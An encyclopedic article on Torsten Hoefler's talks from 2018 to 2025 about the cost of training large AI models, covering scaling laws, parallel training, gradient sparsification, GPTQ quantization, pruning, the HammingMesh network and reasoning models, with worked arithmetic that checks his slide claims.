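# Torsten Hoefler's talks on scaling laws and the future of large-model training

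## Scaling laws, training compute and Hoefler's first talks, 2018 to 2020

Torsten Hoefler is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, where he directs the Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory. He works on high-performance computing, the design and programming of supercomputers, and since 2018 he has given keynotes and lectures on applying it to the training of large AI models. On 1 September 2023 he also became chief architect for machine learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, as Ulmer (2023) reported. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awarded him its 2024 Prize in Computing, which carries $250,000. ACM (2025) cited, among other work, his part in defining the algorithms that distribute AI models over supercomputers. Hoefler also has outside interests in the better networks that he argues AI needs. *Torsten Hoefler's Home Page* lists long-term consulting on large-scale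 AI and networking for Microsoft, which needs such networks. He also helps to design them, and in an interview with ACM (2024) he mentioned co-chairing the transport working group of Ultra Ethernet, an open industry standard that adapts Ethernet to AI and supercomputing traffic.

### Loss, compute and the size of the bill

Hoefler's talks start from scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers measure size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They measure data in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, and computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. A language model's error, or loss, is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about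 14% for the right token, and a loss of 1 to about 37%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L fell as a power of the compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens, and the formula assumes that the developer divides the compute optimally between model size and data. Nearly all of Hoefler's later argument about cost follows from the small exponent. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. Lowering the loss by 10% takes about 8 times as much compute (0.9^−20), and halving it takes about a million times as much (2^20).

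The million is an illustration, not a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the law with a floor, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, and treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Under this law, extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above L∞, so if L∞ is more than half of a model's loss, no amount of compute will halve that loss.

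The 2020 fit is also outdated in how it divides compute between model size and training text. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, instead recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, based on more than 400 training runs. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. The large models of 2020 were trained on one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and developers now often go far beyond 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run.

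Under either version, each further step of improvement multiplies the compute needed, so progress continues only if budgets also multiply or each operation gets cheaper. Hoefler works on making operations cheaper. He draws conclusions from scaling laws rather than deriving the laws himself, and two of his slide decks from 2025 place them on a timeline and contain no formula.

The compute for a training run is easy to estimate. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count six operations per parameter per token:

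C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule omits the computation that grows with context length, which is small for models as wide as those studied. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. No single chip can do that much computation in a useful time. Hoefler's talks began in 2018, two years before GPT-3, with the question of how to divide such work among many chips.

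### Three ways to divide a training run

*Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (Ben-Nun and Hoefler, 2018) surveys 240 works on the subject. Hoefler presented the survey under the same title at a Swiss supercomputing conference in April 2018 and again at the ADAC workshop that year. One of the workshop slides includes the statement "Deep Learning is Supercomputing!" and describes the networks of the day as having 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using at most 8 gigabytes of storage, and taking weeks to train.

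Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the neural network and measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would alter the error. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Ben-Nun and Hoefler describe three ways to spread this step over many processors, which differ mainly in what data the processors have to exchange.

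In data parallelism every processor holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The copies stay identical only if all processors average their gradients before they update, so each step ends with an operation called an allreduce: everyone contributes a list of numbers and everyone receives the combined list. For P processors and m values of γ bytes each, Hoefler's slides give the time of an efficient allreduce on long lists as

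T = 2L·log₂P + 2γmG·(P − 1)/P

where L is the delay of a message and G the time to send one byte. As P grows, the second term approaches 2γmG. Each processor thus handles traffic of about twice the size of the model at every step, however many colleagues share the work. Batch size sets the other limit, since a batch of 8,000 examples cannot occupy more than 8,000 processors, and larger batches can cost accuracy. The survey reports that researchers had pushed batches to 64,000 examples without losing much.

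Operator parallelism, which the survey still called model parallelism, splits the individual layers. Every processor receives the whole batch but computes only some of the neurons in each layer. This saves memory because no processor stores the full model, but it requires frequent communication. In a fully connected layer, each neuron needs the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so the processors must exchange their partial results all-to-all after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

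Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different processors, like stations on an assembly line. Each processor sends its output only to the one holding the next layers, and both ends of each transfer are known in advance, so this method has the lightest traffic of the three. However, some processors sit idle when examples don't arrive at a steady rate, and each example has to pass through every processor before it is finished.

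Combining these methods can offset their weaknesses. Ben-Nun and Hoefler cite an early example, the image-recognition network AlexNet, which has most of its arithmetic in one kind of layer and most of its parameters in another. When one method was used for the whole network, the best reported speedup on four GPUs was 2.2 times. Using data parallelism for the first kind of layer and operator parallelism for the second gave a speedup of 6.25 times on eight GPUs. For a model the size of GPT-3, combining methods is closer to a necessity. If 1,024 accelerators hold eight copies of the model, each divided into 16 pipeline stages with every layer split eight ways, each accelerator holds 1/128 of the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that takes under 3 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the whole model. Each accelerator also averages gradients only with the seven others that hold the same piece.

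Engineers now call this 3D parallelism. Hoefler told ACM that the term originated within Microsoft on the basis of the survey, and that most AI training frameworks now use all three levels. He claimed to be among the first to combine them in a single coherent view. That is fair if it refers to the analysis rather than to a working system, since Ben-Nun and Hoefler credit DistBelief, a system from 2012, with running all three at once. Their survey added a common account of the resources each method requires, which a designer needs to decide how much of each to use.

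### Sending only the largest gradients

In November 2018 Hoefler turned to communication in a new talk in Los Angeles, *High-Performance Communication for Machine Learning* (2018). He gave versions of it in Grundlsee, Huddersfield and Bialystok in 2019, and online in June 2020. At Aachen in January 2019, Hoefler (2019) said on a slide in *High-Performance Communication in Machine Learning* that communication is the main bottleneck in deep learning. He proposed sending less data and accepting some inexactness, since training tolerates errors that a physics simulation would not.

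The method Hoefler spent most effort on is top-k sparsification. *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues, 2018) motivates it with AlexNet, where a step takes a few milliseconds of computing and then requires each machine to send about 200 megabytes. With top-k, a machine computes its gradient and adds whatever it held back in earlier steps. It sends the k entries with the largest absolute values and stores the rest locally for the next step. All machines then average what they have received and update their copies of the model identically. In practice k is often below 1% of the entries, so a machine holds back more than 99% of its gradient at each step. A small value stays in the store until it has grown enough to be sent or later gradients cancel it.

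Local selection can go wrong, and the paper gives a toy case with two machines, two parameters and k = 1. One machine has the gradient (−1001, 500), the other (1001, 500). The useful signal is in the second entry, where the two agree, but each machine sends its first entry, and these cancel. The local store corrects this after a delay. If the same gradients repeat, the unsent 500s add up to 1,500 by the third step, which exceeds 1,001, so the machines send them. The convergence proof relies on the assumption that such conflicts remain small. Alistarh and colleagues checked this assumption on two regression tasks and one image network, and it held.

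For simple, bowl-shaped (convex) problems, the proof guarantees that training converges, with a slowdown proportional to n/k, the ratio of all entries to sent ones. Neural networks are not convex, and for them the worst-case result requires each machine to send more than half of its entries, which would defeat the purpose of sending only a few. Alistarh and colleagues call this condition quite restrictive and argue, with supporting measurements, that real gradients are far from the worst case because a few entries account for most of their magnitude. *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning* (2019) lists several later proofs that top-k reaches the same order of convergence as ordinary training if the run is long enough.

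The experimental results are good but come from small models. Alistarh and colleagues trained their image network on four machines and saw a noticeable slowdown when only 0.1 to 1% of entries were sent. For the stronger claim that sending one entry in a thousand loses no accuracy, they rely on earlier work by others, which required careful tuning. The largest practical result in the Aachen slides is a speech-recognition workload at Microsoft, whose training time fell from two weeks to two days with SparCML, a communication library from Hoefler's group. With top-k, machines pick different entries, so the combined list fills up as more of them contribute. SparCML switches to an ordinary full list once the sparse one is no longer more efficient. The speech model had 60 million parameters and GPT-3 has almost 3,000 times as many, so a sevenfold speedup on the speech model is weak evidence about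 GPT-3.

Hoefler was aware of this sort of problem. The same slides give satirical advice on how to mislead people about the speed of deep learning, such as ignoring accuracy when scaling up, reporting only the best run, and leaving out all the tuning runs.

### ISC 2020

GPT-3 appeared a few weeks before ISC, a supercomputing conference that met online in June 2020, and Hoefler spent a good part of a 12-minute review of the field on it. According to AIwire's *ISC 2020* (2020), he called it probably the largest machine learning model ever trained. Its parameter count was nearly 90 times the top of the range on his 2018 slide. He called OpenAI's table of training compute one of the most important in the paper for his audience. The table listed GPT-3 at 314 zettaFLOP, or 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which is within half a percent of the rule of six's estimate.

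He then converted the number into computing time, electricity and money. The run would take 155 years on one V100, the Nvidia GPU then in wide use, at the best published speed. It would use 400 megawatt-hours of electricity and cost nearly $4 million, assuming perfect use and no time lost to communication. These figures imply that each GPU performs about 64 trillion operations a second, draws 300 watts and rents for $3 an hour, so the $4 million is rent, not the power bill. Hoefler also quoted $12 million in GPU credits for the training. AIwire does not explain the difference, but a run at a third of the ideal speed would cost $12 million at the same hourly price. Microsoft, where Hoefler was a consultant, had recently announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, and he described it as quite respectable. The run would take less than six days if the work were spread perfectly over 10,000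 V100s.

Hoefler called Nvidia's new A100, which fits 54 billion transistors on a chip close to the largest that manufacturers could make, a "true engineering marvel". But he doubted that its new number format, TF32, would be of much use to newly written programs, because it moves 32 bits through memory for each number and then calculates with only 19 of them. This was an early instance of the complaint about data movement that dominates his talks from 2021 on.

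Some predictions from these years have held up well. The survey predicted more specialised chips and more compression of trained models, and the 2018 slides predicted that 16-bit arithmetic would become standard in training. By 2020 Google was renting out machines built around a 16-bit format, and Hoefler assumed that GPT-3 had been trained in mixed precision. The 2019 bottleneck claim needs more qualification. In a November 2026 paper listed in *Publications of Torsten Hoefler*, Bonato, Hoefler and colleagues still treat the network as a primary design constraint for AI supercomputers. But their study of workloads on up to 4,096 GPUs also finds cases where a faster network makes little difference.

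Two other expectations proved less accurate. Ben-Nun and Hoefler thought that human teams might not be ingenious enough to find general-purpose networks, and looked to automated search over network designs. Two years later, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a language model of a given size varied by only a few percent over a wide range of depths and widths. Searching over shapes could therefore improve a model much less than adding compute could. At ISC, Hoefler wondered what would happen if someone fine-tuned GPT-3, that is, trained it further for particular tasks, and guessed that OpenAI had not done so because of the expense. He had reason to think so, since OpenAI could not afford to repeat the original training run even after it found a bug in its data cleaning. But fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the original compute, and it soon became a routine step in building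 chatbots.

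## Talks of 2021 to 2023: data movement, compression and cheaper networks

By 2021 Hoefler had broadened his complaint about traffic between machines into a general claim that moving data takes more resources than calculating with it. He organized his 2021 talk *The Three Pillars of Large-scale Deep Learning* around three kinds of data movement: from storage to the accelerators (chips made for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as GPUs), between an accelerator's memory and its arithmetic units, and between accelerators.

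Storage matters most for images and scientific data. Hoefler calculated that an Nvidia A100 training the image network ResNet-50 processes 2,900 pictures a second, or about 333 megabytes, and that reading them in random order takes two solid-state drives per GPU. Software generates this pseudo-random order from a fixed starting number, so each machine can work out in advance which pictures it will need. NoPFS, a system from Hoefler's group, uses this to fetch pictures early and share them between the machines' caches. Storage is hardly a problem for language models, because a token is only a few bytes of text and, by the rule of six, GPT-3 performs about a trillion operations for every token it trains on.

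On traffic between accelerators, Hoefler again argued for top-k and described a way to reduce the time machines spend waiting for each other. In a test on video clips of 29 to 1,776 frames, processing took from 0.2 to 3.4 seconds, so in ordinary data parallelism the fastest machine waits for the slowest. His group's eager-SGD starts averaging before every machine is ready. When the first machine to finish triggered the averaging, training ran 1.64 times as fast as with a standard library, but test accuracy averaged only 60.6%. Waiting for a majority of machines raised accuracy to 69.7% and reduced the speedup to 1.27 times.

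### Where the time goes in a BERT layer

The evidence about memory inside a single GPU comes from a study of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) took one BERT layer running in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and sorted its operations into three classes.

| Operations | Share of arithmetic | Share of running time |
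|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisations (rescaling lists of values) | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise operations (such as adding a constant) | 0.03% | 13.5% |

A matrix multiplication uses each number it loads many times, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The other operations do very little with each number before writing it back to memory. Chip designers have also concentrated on matrix multiplication. The V100 GPU in the study has special matrix units that peak at 125 trillion operations a second, four times the speed of its ordinary units at the same precision. These units don't speed up the other operations, which make up the remaining 0.2% of the arithmetic but take 39% of the time.

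By those figures, eliminating all the time spent outside the matrix multiplications would still leave 61% of the layer's original time, so the layer could run at most 1/0.61 = 1.64 times as fast. Ivanov and colleagues achieved about half of that gain. They cut a forward and backward pass through the layer from 9.14 milliseconds in PyTorch to 7.01 in their version, a speedup of 1.30.

Ivanov and colleagues used two techniques. The first, fusion, merges neighbouring operations into one GPU program so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to memory and back. This and related changes cut data movement by about 23%. The second is choosing each array's layout, the order in which its elements are stored in memory. Layout can have a large effect on speed that is hard to predict. One fused operation took 65 microseconds in its best configuration and 771 in another that looked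 just as sensible. The team therefore timed all feasible layouts and searched for the fastest compatible sequence. Better layouts also sped up some of the matrix multiplications, so part of the gain came from outside the 39%.

The advantage over DeepSpeed, a library that Microsoft had tuned by hand for BERT, was only 8%. The speedup for a full training run of BERT, which includes work outside the layers, was 1.19x. Hoefler's slide gives the 30% as the improvement "for BERT-large", but that figure applies only to a single layer of the model.

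The slide also lists estimated savings over PyTorch of $85,000 for BERT and $3.6 million for GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is 30% of a $12 million training bill, but a program that runs 1.30 times as fast saves only 1 − 1/1.30, or 23%, of its time. The saving would then be $2.8 million, or $1.9 million at the full-model speedup of 1.19. Both amounts assume that OpenAI used software no better than plain PyTorch, and that training time is divided among operations in the same way for GPT-3 as for BERT. The second assumption is probably wrong, because the matrix work per token grows with the square of a model's width, while most of the other work grows only in proportion to it. GPT-3 is 12 times as wide as BERT-large, so the memory-bound share of its training time should be smaller.

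In the BERT figures, moving data clearly takes more time per operation than arithmetic. Matrix multiplication still takes the most time in total, but Ivanov and colleagues argue that even during this step the GPU can't supply data to its matrix units fast enough. They also note that Megatron, a heavily optimised training system, reached only 30% of its GPUs' peak speed.

### Rounding the weights

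In 2023 Hoefler's emphasis moved from training models to running them (inference). He gave a keynote, *Scalable and Efficient AI: From Supercomputers to Smartphones*, in Orlando in June and again in Salt Lake City in August. In its abstract he writes that training is only a small fraction of practical AI computation and that efficient inference is even more challenging. He hoped that compression might eventually bring powerful models to hand-held devices.

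Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Hoefler likes to motivate it by comparing models with the brain. Neurons in the hippocampus can distinguish about 24 connection strengths, which is 4.6 bits of information, whereas models usually store each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) in 16 or 32 bits. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it doesn't show that a language model would work with so few bits. Rounding every weight to the nearest permitted value works at 8 bits but fails badly at 3.

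Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, a paper with Hoefler among its authors, found a better way to round a finished model without retraining it. They try to preserve what each layer outputs, rather than the weights themselves. If W is the layer's matrix of weights and X holds the inputs it receives on some sample text, GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. It rounds the weights in turn and, after each one, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

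Take a neuron with two weights of 0.4 whose inputs are nearly always equal, and suppose only whole numbers are allowed. Rounding to the nearest turns both weights into 0 and wipes out the output. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but then passes the lost 0.4 to the second, which becomes about 0.8 and rounds to 1. The combined weight is now 1, close to the original 0.8. If the inputs had been unrelated, the second weight could not have stood in for the first and GPTQ would have left it alone. In general the adjustment is

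δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

where w_q is the weight in question, quant(w_q) is its rounded value, and H = 2XXᵀ records how the inputs vary together.

An earlier method also passed on the error, but it chose a separate rounding order for every row of the matrix and needed about an hour for a network of 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues noticed that in large layers almost any order works about as well, so all rows can share one order and one set of calculations. For a square matrix as wide as GPT-3, this alone cuts the work by a factor of around 12,000. They also collect the adjustments and apply them in blocks of 128 columns, which leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged but reduces memory traffic, making the program about ten times faster on very large models.

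GPTQ compressed OPT-175B, an openly available model the size of GPT-3, in about four hours on one GPU. Frantar and colleagues measured how much this hurt the model using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. The original model scored 8.34. At 4 bits per weight, GPTQ scored 8.37 and nearest rounding scored 10.54. At 3 bits, GPTQ scored 8.68, while nearest rounding rose to about 7,300.

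Compression degrades small models more, which is a problem for running them on a smartphone. At 3 bits, the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter OPT model rose from 10.13 to 11.61, and that of a 125-million-parameter model almost doubled. Using 4 bits is safer, since the larger model's perplexity then rose only to 10.31, and its weights would take about 6.5 gigabytes.

Hoefler's best-known number from this work, "3 bits → 66 GiB", needs a correction. In *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a later talk that covers the same techniques, he introduces quantization with PaLM-540B, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, and on the next slide gives this result as small enough for one A100. But 540 billion weights at 3 bits take about 200 gigabytes. The number matches a model of 175 billion parameters, and Frantar and colleagues report about 63 gigabytes for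 OPT-175B. With another 9 gigabytes for the stored context of a 2,048-token text, the compressed model just fits into the A100's 80 gigabytes. The uncompressed model needs five such GPUs.

The compressed model also ran 3.25 times as fast on that single A100 as the original did on five, and 4.5 times as fast on a cheaper GPU with slower memory. It was faster because it reads less data, though it does at least as much arithmetic. To produce one token, a GPU has to read essentially every weight once, and reading 3 bits is quicker than reading 16. Frantar and colleagues measured these speedups with one request at a time. A server that answers many requests together reads each weight once for all of them, so it should gain less.

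On another slide, Hoefler credits quantization with a tenfold saving. That is true relative to 32-bit storage, but 3-bit weights are only 5.3 times smaller than the 16-bit weights used as the baseline in the GPTQ paper. *G²PTQ* (2026), a newer method for rounding finished models, still uses GPTQ as a baseline. Neither method makes training cheaper, because both start from a model already trained at higher precision.

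### Setting weights to zero

Sparsity goes further and removes weights altogether. The usual method is to train a full model, set the smallest weights to zero, and train a little more so that the others can compensate. In the 2025 slides, Hoefler sums up the results as 95% sparse ResNet, BERT or GPT models of "essentially same quality" that need up to 20 times less computation. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so a computer that skips the zeros has only 5%, or one twentieth, of the work left.

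The slide cites *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers that makes more cautious claims than the slide does. Several methods removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights with no loss of accuracy. The number of operations could be cut by 50 to 80% without significant loss, for a potential speedup of up to five times. BERT could lose 40% of its weights in one study and up to 70% in another before its general abilities suffered. A method that prunes BERT while adapting it to a single task removed up to 97% of the weights and performed much better at that level than competing methods, though this is a weaker claim than matching the full model. These results don't support 95% sparsity for a general-purpose model like GPT.

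Storage also reduces the gain, because a computer that keeps only the surviving weights must record where they belong. Hoefler and colleagues compare ways to store a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, or 100 megabytes. At 95% sparsity, 5 million weights survive. One efficient scheme stores the distance from each surviving weight to the next, which takes 10 bits if no gap reaches 1,000. Each surviving weight then takes 18 bits and the whole matrix 11 megabytes, so the matrix shrinks about ninefold rather than twentyfold.

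Quantization makes the problem worse, because the position takes just as many bits when the weight has only 3. At 13 bits each, 5 million weights with their positions take 8 megabytes, against 200 for the full matrix at 16 bits per weight. That is a factor of 25, which a tighter code for the positions would improve somewhat. In his slides, Hoefler credits compression as a whole with a hundredfold gain, one of the factors in the thousandfold cost reduction he claimed in later talks. Multiplying the gains from quantization (5.3) and sparsity (20) gives about 107, but this leaves out the bits for the positions.

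Hardware is the bigger obstacle. GPUs are fast because they process dense blocks of numbers in lockstep, which is hard to do when the weights left after pruning are scattered. Hoefler and colleagues cite one study in which a GPU ran a 90% sparse workload more slowly than if it had multiplied all the zeros, and another in which an 89% sparse AlexNet ran 25% slower on an ordinary processor. Nvidia's A100 supports sparsity only in a fixed pattern that keeps two of every four weights, so it can at most halve the arithmetic. Removing whole neurons or blocks suits existing chips better but usually loses more accuracy. Purpose-built chips did far better in research, and one ran sparse layers 13 times as fast as a GPU.

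The usual recipe does not reduce the cost of training, because it begins with a full training run. Some methods keep the network sparse from the start, but Hoefler and colleagues also collect evidence that oversized dense networks are easier to train and that sparse ones tend to get stuck in worse solutions. The survey also covers a looser kind of sparsity, in which only part of the model runs, depending on the input. Many large language models now work this way, sending each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. GPUs run these models efficiently because each expert is dense, but each token has to be sent to the accelerators that hold its experts.

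### HammingMesh

Faster processing requires the network to carry more data per second, and conventional networks of that capacity are very expensive. In *HammingMesh*, Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022) proposed a cheaper network topology, or pattern of links and switches joining the accelerators. Hoefler developed much of the idea during a sabbatical at Microsoft, where half of the authors worked. The paper cites a patent and a patent application on the design.

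Supercomputers and data centres often use a fat tree, a hierarchy of switches in which any half of the machines can send to the other half at full speed. Large training runs rarely need that, because when engineers split a model by data, layers and operations at once, each accelerator exchanges data mainly with a few fixed neighbours in rings. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that for 16,384 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit link, this ring pattern needs at most 51 terabytes a second between the two halves of the network. A fat tree can carry 410, so the owner pays for eight times the required capacity.

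HammingMesh places the accelerators in small grids, for example four by four, on circuit boards. Short, cheap metal traces connect each accelerator to its neighbours. The boards form a larger grid. Switches join the left and right edges of all boards in a row, and other switches join the top and bottom edges of all boards in a column. A message to a board in a different row and column passes through one board in between. Because the switches can connect any boards in the same row, a training job doesn't need adjacent boards and can skip a broken one. This is the main advantage over a torus, an older design in which every accelerator connects only to its neighbours and the edges wrap around.

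The design sacrifices global bandwidth, the speed at which every accelerator can send to every other. With boards of a × a accelerators, the capacity between the two halves of the machine is 1/(2a) of what the accelerators can send, so larger boards are cheaper but restrict global traffic more. The paper's estimates for about 16,000 accelerators show this trade-off. The last column gives the simulated time of one GPT-3 training step, of which 31.8 milliseconds is computation.

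| Network | Cost | Allreduce bandwidth per dollar (fat tree = 1) | Global bandwidth | GPT-3 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fat tree | $680 million | 1 | 98.9% | 34.8 ms |
| Fat tree with upper levels cut by 75% | $271 million | 2.5 | 24.0% | 37.5 ms |
| HammingMesh, 2×2 boards | $224 million | 2.8 | 25.0% | 41.7 ms |
| HammingMesh, 4×4 boards | $43.3 million | 14.5 | 10.5% | 49.9 ms |
| Torus | $39.5 million | 15.7 | 1.1% | 72.2 ms |

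The $680 million pays for 20,480 switches at $14,280 each and nearly 800,000 cables. The version with 4×4 boards needs 1,024 switches. Hoefler and colleagues took list prices from March 2022 for 100-gigabit parts and assumed that 400-gigabit parts would keep the same price ratios. They left out the cost of the circuit boards and of the small switch that every accelerator must contain to pass on its neighbours' messages, treating both as part of the accelerator's price. This omission favours HammingMesh, which relies on them most.

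On his slides, Hoefler claims bandwidth "10-15x cheaper" than today's topologies, which corresponds to the 14.5 in the table. That figure is for allreduce, the averaging operation in data parallelism, on 4×4 boards compared with a full fat tree. For all-to-all traffic, which experts generate, the same network's advantage is only 1.7 times. With 2×2 boards, the allreduce advantage falls to 2.8. Compared with the slimmed-down fat tree, a more natural comparison for this workload, the 4×4 version is about six times cheaper. The torus is cheaper still, and Google was already using tori for its own AI chips, so "today's topologies" can't include those. The cluster size also helps, because at 16,384 accelerators a single 64-port switch can still serve a complete line of 4×4 boards, while a larger machine would need extra layers of switches.

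A cheap network can also waste money if expensive accelerators have to wait for it. In the GPT-3 simulation, a step takes 43% longer on 4×4 boards than on the full fat tree, so an owner would need roughly 43% more accelerators to finish in the same time. At the paper's prices, HammingMesh is still cheaper overall if each accelerator costs less than about $87,000, including its share of the building and everything else. Against the slimmed-down tree, the break-even point is about $39,000. The simulation probably overstates the delay because it assumes 32-bit numbers, which double the traffic of the 16-bit formats common in training.

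## Talks of 2024 and 2025: three eras of scaling and a thousandfold cost cut

By 2025 Hoefler was presenting compression and cheaper networks as part of a longer history of AI, in a lecture subtitled *Three Eras in The Age of Computation*. He gave it in Abu Dhabi, in Paris in June 2025 and in Providence, Rhode Island, that September. In the Providence slides, *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (Hoefler, 2025), he names each era after what developers were scaling: first model size, then training data, then the reasoning that models do before answering.

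The era of model-size scaling runs from the transformer of 2017, the network design behind nearly all language models, to GPT-3 in 2020. Hoefler stresses how well the transformer suits supercomputers, since nearly all of its work is matrix multiplication, which engineers can easily divide among many GPUs. In his account, the problem changed when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and companies had to build a business serving millions of customers, because the cost of running a large model grows with every customer, while training it is a one-time cost.

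### Smaller models, longer training

Hoefler dates the era of data scaling from Llama, a family of openly available models that Meta launched in 2023. Developers now cut costs by training smaller models on more and better text. He adds on the slide that this takes even more compute for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The arithmetic supports this, though using more compute seems an odd way to save money.

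Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six, more than twice as much as GPT-3. Running a model takes only about two of those six operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion operations for the small model and 350 billion for GPT-3. The small model therefore needs about a twentieth of the compute per output token. Its total compute, including training, falls below GPT-3's after about 1.2 trillion output tokens. A service with 10 million users who each generate 1,000 tokens a day would reach that in four months.

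With the same training compute, the developer could have followed the Chinchilla paper's recommendation and trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model should have a lower loss, but it would need nearly ten times as much compute to generate each token. The small model can compete with GPT-3 because GPT-3 was trained on so little text for its size, fewer than two tokens per parameter compared with the small model's 1,875.

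This strategy also uses up text quickly. A trillion-parameter model trained at the same ratio would need 125 times as many tokens as the small one. Hoefler quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because there is only one internet.

### Reasoning as search

Hoefler proposes to get around the shortage of text by teaching models to reason. In the simplest version, the user asks the model to proceed step by step. Later versions sample several chains of reasoning and take the most common answer, or arrange partial solutions in a tree so that several attempts can share the same first steps. Hoefler then discusses Go, because AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had already combined neural networks with tree search.

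For the reasoning version, Hoefler describes two language models. The policy model generates candidate next steps. If the task is to sort a list of numbers, these might include a useful step, such as splitting the list into two balanced sets, or a useless one, such as noting that the numbers are blue. The value model scores each partial solution. Engineers build it by replacing a language model's next-token output layer with one that outputs a single number, and training the model on problems with known answers, such as maths exercises.

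The score estimates how likely a partial solution s is to lead to the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an estimate that amounts to

V(s) ≈ (correct answers among M completions of s) / M

If 8 of 32 attempts to finish from s succeed, V(s) is 0.25. Monte Carlo tree search keeps extending the tree. It favours steps with high scores, but also tries rarely visited steps to which the policy model assigns a high probability. Eventually it chooses the most promising step and starts again from there.

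Hoefler warns that this takes up to thousands of inferences per reasoning step. His Go slide suggests how the number could get so high. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, expanded the tree up to 1,600 times per move. If each expansion called each of the two models once, a reasoning search of that size would need 3,200 calls per step, or 64,000 for a 20-step solution.

In the abstract of the lecture, *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Hoefler calls the potential benefit "constructive hallucination". He means that the model makes up new hypotheses and tests them through chains of reasoning, so that it can produce knowledge absent from its training text, whereas hallucination usually means making up something false. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a design guide that Hoefler co-wrote, similarly argues that ordinary language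 models interpolate within their training data while reasoning models can extrapolate beyond it.

They compare this to AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can likewise check a formal proof or run a program. A hypothesis in medicine can be checked inside the system only by another language model, trained on answers people already know. The idea is therefore much more convincing for maths and code than for empirical science.

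### What reasoning models do in practice

Leading reasoning models probably don't search in this way when they answer a question. Hoefler seems to have thought that OpenAI's o1 did. That model opened the era of reasoning scaling in 2024, and he quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compared calling it a language model to calling AlphaGo a "convnet", the type of neural network AlphaGo contains. Besta and colleagues are more careful, writing that reasoning models "likely" include tree search or a simpler related method. They list o3, the successor to o1, only as "potentially" a model with an explicit search. They class Alibaba's QwQ as implicit, meaning that its weights contain the whole reasoning procedure and no separate program directs it.

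Later accounts favour the implicit version. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), reasoning models from o1 onwards are essentially just language models that developers train to write long reasoning traces, which the models then take as further input. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, explains that GRPO samples several answers to a question and scores each one relative to the group, without using a value model. GRPO therefore lacks half of the design in Hoefler's lecture.

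Some specialised systems, such as Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, use tree search. Developers may also use it during training, since Besta and colleagues point out that training can transfer an explicit search into a model's weights. OpenAI has not published the full design of o1 or o3, so those models may use some search too. But reasoning models usually cost more because they write much more text before they answer.

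### Token prices

Near the end of the lecture, Hoefler shows OpenAI's prices per million tokens. The table gives the cheapest and most expensive models he lists for each date.

| Date | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GPT-3, $60 | GPT-3, $60 |
| October 2022 | GPT-3.5, $20 | GPT-3.5, $20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, $2 | GPT-4, $120 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, $30 | GPT-4 Turbo, $30 |
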